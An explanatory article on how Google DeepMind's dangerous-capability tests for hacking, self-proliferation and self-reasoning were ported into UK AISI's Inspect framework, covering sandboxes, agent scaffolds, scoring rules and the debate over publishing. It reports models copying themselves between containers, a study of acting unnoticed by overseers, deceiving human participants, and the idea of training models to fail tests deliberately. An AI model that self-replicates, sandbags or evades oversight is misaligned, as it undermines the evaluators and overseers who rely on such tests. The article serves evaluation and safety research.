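# How Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests have been reused by government institutes and open evaluation frameworks

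## What are these evaluations, and what is Inspect?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, regardless of what it tends to do in ordinary use. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its suite of tests in March 2024 and later published some of the tasks. Contributors to a public repository then rebuilt those tasks for Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. These rebuilt versions, called ports, let people outside Google run the tests on any model they have access to, though the ports sometimes differ slightly from what Google DeepMind ran.

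### Google DeepMind's tests of 2024

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the general case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, ten months before the suite appeared. The group, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Ability needs its own test because a user may deliberately misuse a well-behaved model, and because the training meant to make it well-behaved may have failed. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or goals that its developers did not intend. They define extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

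They listed nine dangerous capabilities in 2023. Mary Phuong, one of the co-authors, then worked with a team at Google DeepMind to turn part of the list into tests. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* presents these tests, which cover four areas. Persuasion and deception is the ability to shape what people believe and do, including by misleading them. Cybersecurity is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Self-proliferation is an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, set up copies of models and improve itself without human help. Self-reasoning is a model's ability to reason about its own settings and surroundings and to act on that reasoning. It is similar to what the 2023 list calls situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used in the real world. Tests for chemical, biological,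 radiological and nuclear weapons were still in development.

The team ran the tests in January 2024 on the Gemini 1.0 models, which Google had released the month before. It found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. It also hired eight superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, to estimate, among other things, when later models would cross some of the thresholds.

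A negative result of this sort is weaker evidence than it looks. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may be due to a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, and a more patient tester might have got the same model to succeed. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's abilities elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. This is one reason for outsiders to want the tasks as well as the published scores, since they can then try harder or test newer models. Google DeepMind has its own reasons to maintain the tests. According to Google DeepMind (2024), its Frontier Safety team develops and runs them as part of its work on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

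### The parts of an agent evaluation

A question-and-answer test is easy to reuse because the developer publishes a table of questions and correct answers, and anyone can send the questions to a model and check its responses against the table. Hacking and self-proliferation tasks do not fit in a table because they test an agent, which is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by running commands and reacting to the results.

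A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which the player looks for a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. In an invented example, a company runs a staff directory as a web application on a server, and a file on that server contains the flag. The first part of the evaluation is the task description. It is a few sentences long and contains the server's address, a request for the flag, and a statement that the model has a terminal on a machine in the same network.

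The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that the model does not practise break-ins on a real network. A sandbox usually consists of containers, which behave like small separate computers inside one physical computer. This challenge uses two, an attacker machine for the model and a victim machine with the directory and the flag. The developer describes each container in a build file and the connections between them in a configuration file. The software starts a fresh set of containers for every attempt, so that one attempt cannot affect the next.

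Inspect's automatic configuration gives a container no network access, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*. The staff-directory challenge cannot use this configuration because the attacker must be able to reach the victim. Its author has to write one by hand. The handwritten configuration replaces the automatic one completely, so the containers can reach the internet unless the author restores the restriction. The sandbox also confines only the commands that a program sends into it. A web-search tool, for instance, runs outside it.

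The model only produces text. An agent scaffold, the program around the model, turns that text into action. It sends the model the task description and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command on the attacker machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer. Small decisions in the scaffold's design can significantly affect the result. For example, if the model outputs that it is giving up, one scaffold ends the run and another prompts it to continue, so the second will sometimes record a success where the first records a failure.

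A stuck agent could run for days without a limit, so the developer caps the number of messages, the running time or the cost. The cap also affects how hard the test is. The default in Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the documentation of the ported CTF suite, is 50 messages, so a model that would have found the flag at message 60 fails under that default.

The last component is the scorer, the code that turns a finished run into a result. In the staff-directory challenge, it only has to check whether the submitted answer contains the flag. CTF challenges are easy to score this way because a model cannot guess a long random string, and merely claiming success does not count. Other agent tasks have no such string. Anthropic, the AI company, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The scorer has to check the database for the reservation.

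Most of these parts are files, and a developer can publish files. The rest falls to whoever wants to run the test.

| Part | What the developer can publish | What each user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The text | Nothing |
| Sandbox | Build and configuration files, or finished container images | A computer with container software and enough disk space |
| Agent scaffold | The code of a default agent | Nothing, or an agent of the user's own |
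| Model | Nothing | Access to a model, usually through a paid account |
| Limits | Default values | The time and money that a run consumes |
| Scorer | The code | The flag, if the developer withheld it |

Users must supply some of what these evaluations need, and the requirements can be substantial. In Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the maintainers of the ports recommend at least 35 gigabytes of free disk space, and more for some evaluations, including Google DeepMind's. Some self-proliferation tasks also need a live account with an outside company or access to the open internet, which can't be packaged in a file.

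### Inspect

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, was new to this work when Google DeepMind's paper came out. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models, covering cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous systems, and it published the headline results in May, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It released its testing software, Inspect, for free on 10 May, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), which claims that no state-backed body had released an AI safety testing platform for wider use before. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped that other safety institutes, research organisations and academics would build on it. The institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs and uses it to run many of its own evaluations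 of the most advanced models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

Inspect has its own names for the parts of the staff-directory challenge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* compares an evaluation to a recipe with three necessary ingredients:

- The dataset is a list of samples. In a CTF suite each challenge is one sample, with its task description, the correct flag and any files to copy into the sandbox.
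- The solver is whatever produces the answer. For a plain question it can be a single call to the model, and for a CTF challenge it is the agent scaffold. Inspect comes with a ready-made one, called ReAct, which runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing described above.
- The scorer grades the answer against the target.

The sandbox and the limits are also settings in the same recipe, so a complete CTF evaluation can be very short. The worked CTF example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* takes about twenty lines of code. The institute condensed it from the port of another hacking suite that Google DeepMind had used.

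A user can replace the model, solver, sandbox, message limit or number of repetitions from the command line, without changing the author's code. Replacing the dataset, scorer or metrics takes a little programming. This flexibility is very useful for elicitation, where the aim is to try a better agent on the same challenge. It also means that two people who report scores on the same Inspect task may have run different experiments. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell, but the two people can check, because Inspect logs each run and can export its settings.

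One more setting will matter later. Models do not answer the same way each time, so a single attempt proves little, and Inspect can repeat every sample. It calls each repetition an epoch: ten epochs are ten independent attempts. Somebody then has to decide how ten results become one. Suppose a model finds the staff-directory flag in three attempts out of ten. By default Inspect takes the mean, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains, so the score is 0.3. Under a rule that counts a challenge as solved after one success, the score is 1. A third option, pass@k, estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts. With n attempts and c successes the usual formula is

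pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For k = 5 this gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. So the same ten runs support a score of 30%, 92% or 100%. None of the three is wrong. The mean describes how reliable the model is, while the other two suit a tester who worries about an attacker with time for several attempts.

### Inspect Evals

Inspect is the framework and contains no hacking challenges of its own. Those are in Inspect Evals, a public repository of evaluations that run in Inspect. Different teams run the two projects, and Jay, who heads technology and standards for the repository, has admitted that the names are confusing. Inspect Evals began as a joint effort of UK AISI, the Vector Institute (a Canadian AI research centre) and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that now maintains it under contract to UK AISI. Arcadia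 Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a page on the funding site Manifund, gives the official launch date as November 2024. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) agrees, stating in mid-2025 that the repository had been published eight months earlier.

In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire of UK AISI wrote that organisations had been privately writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which led to duplicated work, a lack of peer review and fewer evaluations run than anyone would like. Agent benchmarks had been especially slow to set up. The new repository was meant to let anyone run them with a single command and to give people from different organisations one place to improve them. It included Google DeepMind's CTF challenges from the beginning.

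Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is a fair example of the complaint. It had spent about a year developing a framework for its own use and had run tens of thousands of samples through it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it replaced that framework with Inspect (*Apollo Is Adopting Inspect*, 2024).

Wasted labour is probably the smaller problem when teams implement the same benchmark separately. Two teams working from the same paper will write different prompts and scaffolds, and Abbas and colleagues warn that such choices can change a model's performance significantly, with the best choice varying from model to model. Mistakes are a more serious problem. When a tool in an agent test is broken, the model fails, and the results look the same as if it lacked the ability. In a dangerous-capability test, this error makes the model seem safer, so people are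 less likely to look for it. The maintainers of Inspect Evals therefore read the logs of new contributions to see whether a human or a strong model could have completed the tasks. A team working alone can do the same, but nobody outside can check that it did.

The repository's effect is harder to establish. It has grown from dozens of evaluations at launch to more than 70 by mid-2025, and the Inspect documentation now lists over 200, so there is clearly less need to rewrite the code. But Abbas and colleagues noted in 2025 that organisations were still using computing power to produce results that others already had, and they proposed a shared database of trusted logs. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offered a common format for recording scores and the circumstances in which they were obtained, which suggests that no such format was yet in wide use. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a single framework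 for dangerous capabilities, counts Google DeepMind's programme among its closest predecessors. It objects that existing efforts are tied to one company, cover one capability, or report separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile. *FUSE* is promoting a rival framework, so its criticisms should be treated with some caution, but the last one matches what the maintainers of Inspect Evals had already conceded about their own field.

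## What did Google DeepMind publish, and what did it hold back?

Google DeepMind published tasks from three suites on GitHub: the CTF challenges it had written itself, the self-proliferation tasks and the self-reasoning tasks. The release contained task descriptions in JSON, the build files for the containers, and the source code of the deliberately vulnerable applications. The company described it as a limited set of resources that would not work without an agent scaffold, which users had to build themselves.

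Google DeepMind released the first tasks between March 2024, when the paper appeared, and September 2024. By then, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) recommended that other AI companies use the CTF and self-reasoning tasks. Google DeepMind released a new set of self-reasoning tasks on 29 April 2025, according to Inspect Evals. The eleven self-reasoning tasks in the port come from the company's 2025 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which also tested whether models can act without their overseers noticing. The port's self-reasoning results should therefore be compared with those in the 2025 paper, not the 2024 one.

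| Area tested in 2024 | What Google DeepMind released | Tasks in Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | Nothing | None |
| Cybersecurity | The CTF challenges it wrote itself | 13 |
| Self-proliferation | Tasks from the 2024 paper | 10 |
| Self-reasoning | Tasks in 2024 and a new set in April 2025 | 11, all from the 2025 paper |

The company's own CTF challenges were only part of its hacking tests. In a July talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) mentioned three suites of challenges that differed in realism and difficulty.

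The repository contains no persuasion tests. Phuong explained that these tests are studies with human participants, in which a model tries to win a person's trust, keep up a lie or talk the person into something against their own interest. Google DeepMind could have published instructions detailed enough for another team to repeat the studies, which is what Stein-Perlman recommends for human experiments. Without the tests, outsiders cannot use the repository to retest what Listwan (2024), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, considers the most mature capability in the 2024 paper. The models moved participants' beliefs towards wrong answers by around 10 percentage points, even though the participants had been warned that the model might lie.

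### The missing scaffold

Phuong said in her talk that her team had recently started to work on elicitation, and that its scores rose by roughly another 30% within a few weeks. This gives some idea of how much the testers' own effort affects the results. A user who starts with the published files and a simple agent loop has none of that work to build on.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai object that Google DeepMind and OpenAI released too little detail about their scaffolds for others to reproduce the results. They wrote and published their own scaffold, which makes the model state what it still lacks and plan three steps ahead. With this scaffold, 11 of 32 models started a working copy of themselves in another container at least once in ten attempts. Google DeepMind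 had found much weaker abilities in Gemini 1.0.

Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier testers failed to get the best out of their models, but they admit that they could not confirm this without seeing the scaffolds. The results could also differ because the Fudan group tested only models released after Gemini 1.0, or because its task was different: the model received credentials for a simplified local service and copied itself between containers on one machine. If Google DeepMind had published its scaffold, the Fudan group could at least have tested whether the scaffold explained the disagreement.

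Three sources discuss why a company might withhold such details, but none gives Google DeepMind's own explanation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of companies' reports on chemical and biological tests, suggests that elicitation details might help attackers or have commercial value. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. In 2024, Stein-Perlman was less worried about sharing elicitation details because the companies' methods looked basic to him and he saw no powerful secret techniques to protect.

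### The missing self-proliferation tasks

Inspect Evals has ten self-proliferation tasks, numbered SP01 to SP12 with SP06 and SP11 missing. Four involve basic equipment: setting up an email account, installing a language model, installing a web-browsing agent and creating a Bitcoin wallet. Three others involve tracking an employee, building a product and producing a celebrity endorsement. The last three are machine-learning tasks: making a model run more efficiently, training a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) and implementing a research paper.

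Two accounts of the 2024 paper mention a further task called Worm, named after malicious programs that spread from one computer to another. Pan and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's finding that both Gemini 1.0 models wrote worms containing logic errors. *Analyzing DeepMind's probabilistic methods*, a 2024 post by researchers who examined the paper's statistics, quotes the company's remark that milestones for this task were hard to define.

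The port does not include Worm, which may be one of the two tasks missing from its numbering. The port's documentation refers to "the 10 self-proliferation tasks" and does not explain the gaps, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind withheld two tasks or the contributors left them out.

### How the ports hide the answers

AI companies train their models on text from the web, including public code on GitHub. If a flag appears in that text, a later model may remember it and submit it without breaking into anything, so the contributors to the CTF port replaced every flag in the public build files with a placeholder. The real flags are inside finished container images, which the software downloads when someone runs the evaluation, according to Inspect Evals.

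People who build the images themselves have to insert their own flags. The scorer reads the correct flag from the running sandbox, so a tester who suspects that a model has memorised the flags can build new images with different ones and repeat the test. However, the build files and application code are still public and show how each machine is vulnerable, so a model that had learned them could use that knowledge to find the new flags too.

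The self-proliferation port contains more material to protect, because its milestones come with solutions and hints. The contributors published the parts they considered safe as plain text and put the rest in an encrypted archive, with the password in the setup instructions. They say they did this to keep the solutions from being scraped from GitHub and used as training data, which could invalidate the benchmark.

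The encryption should keep the solutions out of most automatic collections, because a program that collects text from millions of repositories is unlikely to read the instructions in each one and unlock its archives. It doesn't stop a company from deliberately training on the tasks, and any reader can open the archive with one command.

The solutions can also leak after setup, because the setup program unpacks them into the ordinary task files. If a user later uploads that working copy to a public repository, the solutions will be online in plain text. The agents being tested also have unrestricted web access, so a capable one could find the original repository and follow the same instructions as a human. By default, a person has to approve each of the agent's steps and could notice this.

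The documentation of the self-reasoning port describes neither protection. The tasks use realistic but invented names for people and companies because a model might infer from obviously fictional ones that it was being tested. Contamination could do a different kind of damage here, because a model that had seen the tasks during training might recognise the test anyway.

### The argument over publishing

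Stein-Perlman argues that publishing tests lets outsiders check their quality and suggest improvements, and lets other companies adopt them. Anyone with enough detail can also run the tests and compare scores. He rated Google DeepMind above OpenAI and Anthropic for explaining its methods and reporting its results, but worst of the three at sharing its models with outside evaluators before release. Publishing tasks therefore does not guarantee access to the models, and without early access, outsiders can only use the tasks on models that have already been released.

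Outside scrutiny has already found a serious problem in the 2024 paper, in the way it estimates small chances of success. If an agent completes a long task once in 400 attempts, a tester would need hundreds of expensive runs to see a single success. Google DeepMind's team therefore divided tasks into milestones, started the agent from each one in turn, and multiplied the results:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

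Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone when the first is complete. If each of two milestones has a 1/20 chance, the chance of completing both is 1/400, and 100 attempts at each milestone are enough for a rough estimate. If the agent never got past a milestone, the team used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates several possible actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and a human expert chooses the first useful one. If that action is number i on the list, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)).

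*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks, most of them from the public benchmark GAIA. It compared the methods' estimates with success rates measured over 100 full runs of each task. When only the final answer counted, the milestone method underestimated the success rate, and for seven of the ten tasks the measured rate lay outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. The models often found solutions that did not follow the prescribed milestones.

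Expert best-of-N was worse and underestimated success on every task. Even if the expert chooses the first action on the list, that step halves the estimate, so a task with ten trivial steps gets an estimate of at most 1/1,024. Both errors make a model look safer than it is.

In an earlier post, the group described the same weakness in Google DeepMind's Build product task, where an agent could easily complete the third milestone before the second. The group considered the Bitcoin wallet task a good fit for milestones because its steps can hardly be done in any other order.

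Three of the paper's five authors listed themselves as independent, and a company that shared its tests privately with a few chosen evaluators might well have overlooked them. However, they worked from Google DeepMind's published description and used other tasks, so their result supports publishing methods more than it supports publishing tasks. The adoption of the tasks does support publishing them, since nobody could have ported them without the files.

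One argument against publishing an evaluation is contamination, which happens when models are trained on the test. Jay of Inspect Evals suggests that before open-sourcing an evaluation, people should ask whether they would be happy for leading AI companies to train on it. He thinks the answer may be yes for a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty. It is harder to say yes for a hacking test, because training on it could make the model better at hacking as well as inflate its score.

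Companies may also have the opposite incentive, to score poorly. Listwan points out that they compete on mathematics and programming benchmarks but may hesitate to draw attention to dangerous abilities. A company that knew the tasks in advance could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. The UK AI Safety Institute had a more general concern about manipulation from early on. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* states that it keeps the details of its methods confidential for this reason, a policy that the trade association techUK (2024) reported in February of that year. The institute later helped found Inspect Evals, so it does not oppose all open tests.

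Misuse is another objection to publishing tests, and Stein-Perlman considers it most serious for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, which could contain dangerous information. The objection is weaker for the tasks that Google DeepMind released, because an attacker would probably learn little from them. Phuong described CTF challenges as toy examples designed mainly for entertainment and training, and she said that none of the company's tests was yet hard enough to justify drastic action if a model passed. She also wanted much harder tests, though, and the case for publishing the easy ones may not apply to those.

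As a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing, Stein-Perlman proposes that companies share sensitive tests privately with governments, other companies and outside evaluators, and publish a small, partly random selection with transcripts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* supports part of this proposal, since publishing a single question carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark. A small sample lets readers judge the quality of a test but not reproduce the overall score.

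*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several levels of private sharing. At the lowest level, a company only answers yes-or-no questions about its internal tests. At higher levels, it explains its methods or hands over full transcripts, with non-disclosure agreements or strict security for hazardous material. The higher levels give evaluators much more information, but the company still chooses who the evaluators are.

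A private test can leak when someone uses it. An evaluator who tests a company's model through the company's servers has to send the tasks to those servers, where the company may be able to read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and model owners need privacy, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it.

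## How does the capture-the-flag suite run in Inspect?

The ported CTF suite has 13 challenges, which run in containers on the user's own computer. A single command starts all of them. Inspect runs each challenge ten times by default, so testing one model takes 130 runs. Google DeepMind built the vulnerable machines, but the contributors to the port had to find another agent to attack them. They also appear to have kept Inspect's usual way of averaging scores, which can give a very different figure from the one Google DeepMind reported.

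### The 13 challenges

Inspect Evals lists the kinds of weakness that the challenges cover:

- Web application flaws are programming mistakes in a website that let a visitor see or do something that the owner did not intend.
- Off-the-shelf exploits are ready-made attacks on known weaknesses in existing software. The difficulty lies in recognising which program the victim runs and which attack fits it.
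- The database challenges ask for information from a database that its owner has not protected properly.
- Linux privilege escalation begins after a break-in. The attacker has an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine and needs an administrator's.
- Password cracking means recovering a password from the scrambled form that a computer keeps of it. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

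### One run from start to finish

Inspect reads the challenge's configuration file, downloads any container images the computer does not already have, and starts the attacker and victim machines. It then sends the model the task description. In four challenges that involve guessing or cracking passwords, the description includes a hint to use short lists of candidate passwords on the attacker machine. The hints are on by default, but users can turn them off.

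The model acts through tool calling. It fills in a structured request that names a tool and the input to give it, in this case a command for the attacker machine's Linux terminal.

The default agent is ReAct, Inspect's ready-made loop of reasoning and acting. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the loop continues until the model calls a tool to submit its answer. Models sometimes stop too early, for example by writing that they are about to submit the flag without calling the tool. Inspect's agent then sends a message telling the model to continue using its own judgement, or to submit if it believes it has finished.

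The run also ends when the conversation reaches 50 messages. A command normally takes two messages, one for the request and one for the output, so the model has about two dozen commands. This is plenty for the easiest challenges. The security company Dreadnode built a separate version of the suite for its own platform, and Dreadnode's *Write a CTF Agent* shows GPT-4.1 solving an easy database challenge in 4 steps. With a much shorter task description, the same model needed 13. These are single runs, but they suggest that when a description leaves out a few details, the model can use a good part of the commands available to make up for them.

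The ReAct agent allows only one submission by default, so a wrong answer ends the run even if the model has used only ten messages. The port of InterCode, another hacking benchmark, allows three wrong submissions by default, according to Inspect Evals' *InterCode*.

The scorer then checks the model's answer against the flag and marks the run as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. A model can therefore break into the victim machine and display the flag but still fail, because it submits the wrong string or runs out of messages before submitting. In Dreadnode's version, the software searches the output of every command for the flag, and the model passes as soon as the flag appears. This is arguably better for a dangerous-capability test, because the break-in is the dangerous part and a mistake in reporting it should not make a model look safer. However, Dreadnode's rule also passes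 a model that prints thousands of lines and never notices the flag among them.

A model may fail a challenge because it refuses the task or because its provider's filter blocks the request. The ReAct agent has an option to resend refused requests, which UK AISI recommends for borderline cases because a second try sometimes succeeds. Dreadnode's instructions describe the model as an authorised security tester in an isolated environment, which may also reduce refusals. A tester who sees a low score should check for refusals before concluding that the model can't hack.

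### What the port kept and what it added

The task descriptions and the vulnerable machines come from Google DeepMind. The contributors made what they call minor modifications to the build files. They also followed the 2024 paper by making ten attempts at each challenge and giving the password hints. An earlier version of the Inspect Evals page lists no option for hints, so anyone comparing a new score with an old one should check whether both runs used hints.

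ReAct is a reasonable replacement for Google DeepMind's unpublished agent. UK AISI describes it as the most common agent design and the baseline for judging more complicated agents, and says it can be surprisingly hard to beat across a varied set of tasks. Phuong's report of quick gains from elicitation is consistent with this, since an agent can improve a lot on one set of challenges without being better in general. Those gains do mean that the default agent's score is only a starting point, and a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should try other agents too. UK AISI notes that a ready-made coding agent such as Claude Code can also attempt a task.

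Dreadnode's agent has a tool for giving up, which saves time when the model is stuck and repeating itself. Dreadnode admits that a model may then abandon a challenge it could have solved with more time. Inspect's agent instead pushes the model to continue, which costs more but is less likely to miss an ability.

In April 2026 the maintainers replaced the older default agent with the current ReAct agent, which reminds the model to use the submission tool whenever the model stalls. They warn that the reminder may lead models to submit earlier. A wrong submission ends the run, so the reminder could make a model fail some challenges it would otherwise solve, although the maintainers give no measurements of the effect.

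The other addition is the prebuilt container images, which hide the flags and save users from building the machines themselves. Everyone who downloads the same images attacks the same machines. A user who builds them from scratch a year later might get newer versions of some programs, which might no longer have a weakness that the challenge depends on.

### One success in ten

Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one of its ten attempts succeeded. To see what this rule does, suppose that a model has the same chance p of success in each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

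P(solved) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance of solving a challenge at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. If the model has the same 20% chance on all 13 challenges, its mean accuracy is 20%, but the expected number of solved challenges is 13 × 0.89, or about 11.6. On average, the model fails four out of five attempts but still solves nearly the whole suite when it gets ten attempts at each challenge.

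| Chance of success per attempt, on every challenge | Chance of at least one success in ten | Expected number solved, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 65% | 8.5 |
| 20% | 89% | 11.6 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 13.0 |

The rule is most sensitive to small abilities. A model needs only about a 7% chance of solving a challenge per attempt to be as likely as not to get credit for it. This makes sense for an early warning, but the rule doesn't penalize failed attempts. Nine failed break-ins might alert the victim in a real network, but in the port each attempt starts with fresh containers and no one is watching for intrusions.

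Each additional attempt adds less to the chance of solving a challenge. At p = 0.2, the second attempt raises that chance by 16 percentage points and the tenth by less than 3. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern in tests of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on other CTF benchmarks. Accuracy rose significantly with more attempts and with more rounds of interaction per attempt, but the gains became smaller. The score therefore depends on the 50-message limit as well as on the number of attempts.

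The challenges in a suite differ in difficulty, so one figure cannot be converted into the other. A model that always solves three of the challenges and never solves the other ten has a mean accuracy of 3/13, or 23%. A second model with a 23% chance on every challenge has the same mean accuracy, but on average it would solve about 12 of them at least once. A reader needs the results for each challenge to tell the two models apart.

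The simple formula also requires the true value of p, which a tester never knows. For the model that found the staff-directory flag in three attempts out of ten, using p = 0.3 gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, compared with 92% from the pass@k formula. The simple formula tends to underestimate this chance when p is estimated from a few attempts. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions* includes it only for comparison and uses the combinatorial formula for scoring.

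### The figure that the port reports

The port appears not to apply Google DeepMind's rule, although its documentation describes the rule and sets the same number of attempts. The documentation's scoring section mentions only a simple accuracy and gives no special way of combining the ten attempts. Inspect should therefore use its default, which Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* also gives as the mean over the attempts. The model in the example above would then score 20%.

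A user can get the original figure by adding one setting on the command line to select the rule Inspect calls `at_least_1`. Taking the maximum of the ten scores gives the same result, and so does pass@10, which with exactly ten attempts equals 1 whenever at least one succeeds. Setting the number of attempts back to ten is not enough because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, changing the number does not change the rule for combining them.

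Inspect can also apply several rules to the same runs, so a tester can report both the mean and the number of solved challenges. Together, the two figures would show whether a model solves challenges reliably or only now and then.

### Published scores

In 2024, Google published a set of scores in *Gemma 2*, the technical report on a family of models that anyone can download. The report calls the suite internal but links it to Google DeepMind's public repository, and cites the 2024 paper for the methods.

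| Model | Challenges solved, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 |

Google's *Model Page* (2024) gives the same result for Gemma 2. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest model in Google DeepMind's original tests. The table omits the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro and does not show which challenges each model solved or how often.

The report also gives some idea of how hard the suite was at the time. Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 37% of the InterCode challenges, 23% of this suite and none of a set based on Hack the Box, a hacking-training platform. The Hack the Box set also has 13 challenges, so a score out of 13 could refer to either suite unless the suite is named.

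The difference between three and four solved challenges means little. A challenge that a model solves in 5% of attempts will count as solved in about 40% of test rounds, so the same model could score three in one round and four in the next. Having only 13 challenges adds to the uncertainty. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends for yes-or-no results from small samples, is 8% to 50% for three solved challenges and 13% to 58% for four. These intervals treat the challenges as a random sample from a larger pool, which is only roughly true of a suite that one team designed.

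By 2025 the suite had become too easy for Google DeepMind's own purposes. The company credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with 11 of the 13 challenges and found that the suite no longer showed much difference between its newest models and the previous generation. One success was still enough for a challenge to count as solved, but the number of attempts across the company's hacking suites now ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge's complexity. This affects comparisons with 2024, because a challenge that a model solves in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of counting as solved after ten attempts and a 79% chance after thirty. Extra attempts probably don't explain the whole rise from 4 to 11, but they could explain part of a smaller gain.

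The port's documentation gives no model scores, so a new user has no number to check a first run against. The 2024 results are a poor substitute because they are consistent with almost any low score. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra had ten attempts at each challenge and solved three challenges, it succeeded in between 3 and 30 of 130 attempts, which is a mean accuracy of 2% to 23%.

The user can still read the transcripts to see whether the tools worked and why the model failed, but this is slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this work for a private suite of 71 CTF tasks, which also ran in Inspect with a ReAct agent and ten attempts per task. Nine models produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long.

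## How can self-proliferation tasks that need real accounts and the internet be shared?

Unlike the CTF challenges, the self-proliferation tasks take place on the real internet, with real email providers and cloud companies, so the contributors could share only the instructions, milestones and code for each test. Each user has to supply the accounts, the machines and a person to approve the agent's actions.

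### The ten tasks

Pan and colleagues summarise the threat behind these tasks as a cycle in which an agent earns money, acquires resources, copies itself and improves itself, and the larger group of agents then earns more. Copies matter because they make an agent hard to switch off. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, argues that a misbehaving agent can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and shut it down. METR had published a similar threat model in 2023, with 12 tasks of its own.

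Google DeepMind chose tasks that cover three functions (maintaining a network of agents, acquiring resources and self-improvement) and the skills they share, rather than testing the whole cycle at once. Because of these shared skills, the tasks match the functions only approximately.

| Group | Tasks | Closest function | Milestones that can run without a web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and wallets | Email setup, Bitcoin wallet | Acquiring resources | 2 |
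| Models and agents | Install model, Install web agent | Maintaining a network of agents | 7 |
| Information and products | Track employee, Build product, Celebrity endorsement | Acquiring resources | 10 |
| Machine learning | Inference efficiency, Distillation, Implement paper | Self-improvement | 13 |

In the "Install model" task, the agent has to install Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a rented machine in Google's cloud and use it to answer a simple question. In the "Install web agent" task, it has to download natbot, an open-source program that lets a language model use a browser, and adapt it to work with a model already on the machine.

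Pan and colleagues object that passing these tasks is less alarming than full self-replication, because neither Mistral 7B nor natbot could go on to copy itself. That is true, but their own test gave the model its computing resources, while several of Google DeepMind's tasks test whether a model can get resources, so neither set covers both getting resources and self-replicating.

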